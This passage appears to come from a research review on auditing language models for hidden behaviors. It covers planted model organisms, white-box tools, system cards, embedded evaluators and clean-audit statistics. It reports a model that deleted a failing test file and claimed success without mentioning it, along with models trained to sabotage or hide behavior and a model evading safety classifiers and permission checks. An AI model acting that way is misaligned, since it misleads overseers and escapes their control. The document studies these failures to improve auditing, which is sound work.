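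Wang and colleagues retrained these 80 models with the same hidden rules, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one response to another. This restored much of the lost quality, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversational ability improved most. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens also worked better on those with more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). The logit lens may therefore rank low in *Pando* partly because the models were damaged.

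The researchers then built 163 model organisms from Llama-3.1 8B, each with one of three medical biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis too readily, treating young patients too aggressively, or giving Asian patients lower doses. An auditing agent investigated each model, and a judge scored its description of the bias from 1 to 5. Honesty steering, SAE features and the Jacobian lens all helped with the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered the score for the age bias by 0.21.

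The black-box results also depended on the model. Agents without white-box tools did better on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. Models closer to the original Llama were not consistently easier or harder to audit. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations across models with different training, so they don't show that restoring a model's abilities would change the audit results.

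### Behaviors that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested white-box tools on unexpected behaviors that models already had. For example, Gemma-3 27B misread a short function that returns random numbers. Its parameters were named "max" and "min", but the code didn't treat them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

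An investigating agent found many such cases by editing prompts and measuring how often the behavior still occurred. The researchers turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change the behavior's rate by at least 30 points. To keep the answers clear, they based true claims only on edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false claims only on edits that had changed it by at most 15.

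Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged how likely each claim was to be true. In the baseline, it saw only the conversation and the claim. In the other conditions, it could also consult activation oracles, SAE features or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either Gemma-3 27B or Qwen3-8B. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the change in AUROC (the probability of rating a random true claim above a random false one) ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 across the settings tested. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't benefit from the tools either.

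Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviors are easier because narrow training leaves unusual content in a model's activations. If a model's activations represent a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation, an activation oracle can pick it out. In the natural cases, the cause is part of the prompt, and the auditor has to identify which part causes the behavior. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behavior.

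The study tested only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because these interventions could come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. They also didn't test gradient attribution, the one kind of white-box tool that helped in *Pando*. Gradients estimate what affects an output, so they might provide some of the missing causal information.

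Each claim also named a possible cause, so Opus didn't have to come up with one. White-box tools might still be useful for suggesting causes. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behavior, and gave two older Claude models only a description of each behavior. For every case, the right cause was among the model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

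### How far the results apply to real hidden behavior

Planted behaviors let researchers check whether an auditor is right, which is rarely possible with a real model. Researchers can see that a tool can find a hidden behavior, and where it fails. Zhong and colleagues argue that failures are especially informative, because a tool that can't find a simple rule in a small model is unlikely to find a complex one in a large model. The damage that Wang and colleagues found weakens this argument, since a badly trained model organism can be harder for some tools to audit than an undamaged model.

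Successes can also be misleading, because researchers usually plant a behavior through brief training on a narrow topic, which can leave traces that a gradually acquired behavior would not. Szablewski and colleagues' results are consistent with this, although they used small models with harmless quirks. Nobody knows which kind of model organism most resembles a frontier model with a real hidden behavior, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds.

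AuditBench also provides little information about false alarms. Every target model has a planted behavior, and the agent can name ten possibilities without losing points for wrong guesses. Testing for false alarms requires models with nothing planted in them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included two such harmless models alongside three that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

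The choice of model organism also affects how reassuring a clean audit is. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behavior, uses scaffolded text completion, and finds nothing. Assuming the tool never gives false alarms, the chance falls to about 1.5% if the tool works as well as it did on AuditBench's document-trained models with SFT, but only to about 7% if it works as well as it did on the transcript-trained models.

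## What unstable rankings mean for auditing frontier models

Most planted-behavior tests use open models, but the models that most need auditing are newer, more capable and usually closed. Anthropic runs interpretability tools on such models before release and publishes some of the results in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks.

### Interpretability in recent system cards

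Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a session in which the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model never mentioned grading in its written reasoning, but AV, a tool that describes activations in words, indicated thoughts about a grader on about 10% of the tokens, with phrases such as "grading will check this".

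Anthropic found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader, though a feature related to knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion. It still trusted AV's signal of grader awareness because it appeared on so many tokens, and suspected that its SAEs were too small to have learned the feature. Anthropic may be right, but a biased tool can make the same mistake on many tokens. The instructions also mentioned rewards for passing tests, so AV's descriptions could partly reflect the prompt. To settle the disagreement, Anthropic would need sessions in which it already knows whether the model is thinking about a grader.

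The same card describes probes for emotion concepts, which Anthropic built from activations on synthetic stories about characters with particular emotions. Anthropic cites evidence that steering with the probe directions changes the model's preferences and behavior in the expected way, and that the probe readings correlate with behavior in varied settings. But the probes respond to emotions in any character, including the user, and mostly track the immediate context.

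Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes monitoring activations for signs of awareness, absent from the model's written output, that it was misbehaving or being tested. The analyses indicated that the model was aware that some of its reckless or destructive actions were transgressive. Grader awareness rose during training, and steering against it changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. The steering result is useful validation because it comes from the audited model and shows that the representation affects behavior.

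White-box analysis is still a small part of the evidence. It takes up about 20 of the 119 pages of that card's alignment assessment, not counting further work on whether the model recognizes tests. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, it takes up about 4 of 49. Most of the other pages are about behavior.

None of the tools described here is a circuit-finding method of the kind MIB ranks, and the laboratories' priorities have moved further from that work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team used to try to understand networks fully by breaking them into components, but now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*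 (2025). The circuit leaderboards therefore affect today's audits only indirectly. Comparisons of SAEs, steering and auditing tools are more relevant, but the rankings they produce also change from model to model.

### Outside assessors with inside access

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is not enough. Some of the most serious risks can arise long before release, while a company uses a model internally, and many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model.

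In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. In November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The table combines OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), with details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026).

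| Assessor | Subject | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitors | Access to versions of the model saved during training, transcripts and monitoring records |
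| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks with a handful of models, including their raw written reasoning |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Only Goodfire's assignment centers on interpretability. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work for OpenAI, which is a fair description because the assessment's main readers are OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire's independence is also open to question. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* (2026), OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, and Anthropic is one of Goodfire's backers. These ties matter more for assuring the public that a model is safe than for finding bugs.

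The assessors' access is also limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to that of an employee. It may use some of its own tools on the models, but its published terms don't mention reading activations or training modified copies, so it isn't clear that Transluce could check a white-box tool on the models it assesses.

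### The inference from small models to large ones

An auditor might choose a tool because it found known behaviors or mechanisms in small open models better than its rivals did. The auditor is then assuming that the frontier model resembles those models in the ways that matter, and that the tool will therefore also be the best, or nearly the best, at finding an unknown problem in the frontier model.

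The first difference is size, since MIB stops at 8 billion parameters and AuditBench at 70 billion. Exact patching of whole components matched integrated gradients on GPT-2 but scored close to chance on Llama-3.1 8B, so a method can fail well within the tested range. If Anthropic is right about its SAEs, the missing grader feature is an example of the same problem at the frontier, where a tool has to grow along with the model.

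Architecture can change what a tool measures, as the shared key-value heads in Qwen2.5 did. Companies often keep such details of their frontier models private, so an outsider may not know which open model is most similar.

Differences in post-training may be the biggest obstacle to applying rankings from test models to frontier models. AuditBench used one base model and the same 14 behaviors throughout, yet the training method determined whether most tools helped at all. Frontier models go through long reinforcement learning, and few of the open test models have had as much. Grader awareness also rose during Mythos 5's training, which suggests that a tool that works on an early version of a model needs rechecking on later ones.

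The task also changes between benchmark and audit. In IOI, the model has to produce one name, while the Mythos Preview session involved many steps, a deleted file and a misleading report. Even on a single model, Llama-3.1 8B, the best attribution patching method on IOI was not the best on MCQA. Tests with planted behaviors are closer to an auditor's task, but tools that read activations did not help predict the causes of unplanted behaviors in Gemma and Qwen.

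Finally, the score may not measure what the auditor needs to know, which is how often a tool catches a serious problem and how often it raises a false alarm. CPR and the steering score in *AXBENCH* measure neither, and AuditBench comes close to measuring the first but not the second.

If each of these five steps independently had a 90% chance of holding, all five would hold only 59% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because the steps are related. A failed step also does little harm if the tool only drops to a close second. On MIB, the attribution patching method that won on GPT-2 was at or near the best of those methods in most cells, though it was far behind in one. Whether the winner changes therefore matters less to an auditor than whether the chosen tool could fail badly.

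### Planting behaviors in the target model

The most direct remedy is to repeat the comparison of methods on the model under audit. The developer trains hidden behaviors into copies of the model, mixes them with harmless copies, and gives them all to auditors who don't know which is which. The copies have the same size and architecture as the audited model and share most of its earlier training. The harmless copies show how often each method raises a false alarm.

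The training is short compared with building a frontier model, but a useful comparison needs many audits. Suppose one tool finds a behavior in 35% of attempts and another in 50%. An experimenter needs about 170 independent attempts with each tool to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Repeated attempts on one behavior mostly show how easy that behavior is to find, so the experimenter also needs many different behaviors. Each behavior requires its own trained copy and a check that the copy shows it.

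Only the developer, or an assessor with permission to train copies, can do this. Realism is also a problem, because a planted behavior can be easier or harder to find than a natural one. Planting each behavior in several ways helps but multiplies the training required.

Steering tests like those in the Mythos 5 card take fewer resources. If a probe claims to detect grader awareness, and steering along its direction changes the model's behavior as expected, the probe has passed a test on the model being audited. But this doesn't show how many cases the probe misses.

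### Combining several tools

Using more than one tool can protect against a bad choice, but the benefit depends on whether the tools miss the same problems. Suppose an auditor has three tools that each catch 40% of problems. If their misses are independent, all three miss about 22% of problems (0.6³), so together they catch about 78%. If they all miss the same problems, they catch only 40%.

The table adds two invented cases in between. In both, half of the problems are harder to find than the other half, and the tools miss problems independently of each other within each half.

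| Pattern of misses | Each tool alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| All tools miss the same problems | 40% | 40% |
| Each tool catches 80% of the easy half and none of the hard half | 40% | 50% |
| Each tool catches 70% of the easy half and 10% of the hard half | 40% | 62% |
| Misses are independent | 40% | 78% |

Much of the apparent benefit of combining tools disappears if some problems are hard for every tool. AuditBench gives some evidence of such problems, because most tools failed to help with the models trained on transcripts and then penalized for confessing. But different tools did well on different behaviors, so their misses do not overlap completely. In theory, three such tools could catch everything if each found what the others missed.

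An auditor can estimate the overlap by recording which planted behaviors each tool finds, not just its success rate. A tool with a mediocre rate is worth adding if it finds behaviors that the others miss. Tools that use different evidence are more likely to do this. SAEs and AV both read activations, so a search of the training data or a set of behavioral tests would probably add more than a third tool that reads activations.

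Every extra tool also adds false alarms. If each of the three tools wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, and these errors are independent, the auditor will get at least one false lead on 27% of harmless models. Following false leads takes time, and on AuditBench the agent did worse with honesty steering than with chat alone.

The same question of overlap arises in Anthropic's safety argument. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic concludes that severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior in general and has gone unnoticed is "very unlikely". It gives four arguments, based on earlier models, adversarially designed training, the training of the current models, and the alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion follows if the arguments would fail for different reasons. A problem that appears suddenly at larger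 scale, which Anthropic lists among the limitations, could weaken several of them at once.

OpenAI's four assessors study different questions, so they don't provide four independent checks either. Together they cover more than one assessor could, but if Transluce misses a problem in the evaluations, that problem may be outside METR's assignment.

### Testing related models and publishing each result

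Companies often train several sizes of a model with similar data and methods. Testing tools on the smaller ones first is cheaper than planting dozens of behaviors in the largest, and it can reveal a trend. If a tool gets steadily worse across three smaller sizes, the auditor has a good reason not to rely on it for the largest. Steady improvement is weaker evidence that the tool will work on the largest, because its performance could still change suddenly at that size. The order of the best tools can also change between sizes. On two sizes of Gemma-2, 23 steering methods ranked similarly overall, but the order of the leading methods changed considerably.

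Auditors can also compare versions of a model saved during training, since the architecture and size stay fixed. Apollo Research and METR will have access to some of these versions at OpenAI. If a tool worked before reinforcement learning but not after it, that would be a clear warning, and averaging the tool's results over all versions could hide the failure.

For the same reason, researchers should publish separate results for each model and type of behavior. The high average of scaffolded text completion on AuditBench, for example, could mislead an auditor whose model learned its behavior from conversations. In guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI writes that useful reports specify the claim an evaluation was designed to support. For an auditing tool, that claim would name the kinds of model and behavior the tool worked on.

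Separate results take little effort to produce, but confidentiality can prevent their publication. Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. That assessment concerned the speed of AI research, and its details could help competitors. A list of which tools found which planted behaviors would probably be less sensitive. If a company still objects, the assessor can at least give the full results to an oversight body, as Transluce will do with a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

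### The case for using imperfect rankings

The existing rankings are still worth considering, and some have held up well. DAS led on nearly every variable in MIB, MAttr led in every cell on CPR, and written prompts beat most steering methods on both sizes of Gemma-2. Random baselines and some weak methods also stay near the bottom. An auditor who can't test tools on the target model should still prefer a method that did well on many models to one that did well on GPT-2 alone.

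Much of an audit also doesn't depend on rankings of white-box methods. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran about 2,300 automated investigations of the model's behavior. Anthropic later monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety classifiers and faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

However, behavioral checks can miss reasoning that a model doesn't write out, which makes white-box tools more important. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AuditBench showed that rankings of black-box tools are also unstable, and an auditor who relies on these tools still has to choose among prompts and test scenarios.

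The best argument for using imperfect tools is that auditors can often check what they find by other means. If an SAE feature leads an auditor to a deleted test file, the auditor can confirm the deletion by reading the transcript. The finding holds even if a better tool would have found it sooner. Claims about what a model was thinking are harder to confirm, but auditors can test some of them by steering the model or changing the prompt.

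### What a clean audit is worth

When the tools find nothing, there is no discovery to check, so the value of the result depends entirely on how often they would have caught a real problem. Let p be the probability of a hidden problem before the audit and s the share of such problems the audit catches. If there are no false alarms, the probability after a clean audit is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

Here p is again 10%, as in the AuditBench example. Someone who trusts the 40% catch rates and thinks the three tools miss different problems can use an s of 78%, which lowers the probability to 2.3%. Someone who thinks they all miss the same problems would use an s of 40%, which lowers it to 6.3%. If the tools don't work on the frontier model at all, the probability stays at 10%.

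An auditor who is unsure whether the tools transfer should average the possible catch rates. Giving equal weight to 78% and 0 produces an s of 39%, so the probability is again about 6.3%. This doubt can therefore weaken a clean result as much as complete overlap between the tools' misses would. If behavioral tests provide most of the evidence, a failure of the white-box tools matters less, but the strength of the clean result then depends on how likely the behavioral tests are to expose the problem.

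Lowering the probability from 10% to 1% would take a catch rate of about 91%. To show that rate with 95% confidence, the audit would have to test at least 32 independently chosen planted behaviors and find every one. Even then, a clean result would be good evidence only about hidden problems roughly as easy to find as the planted ones.
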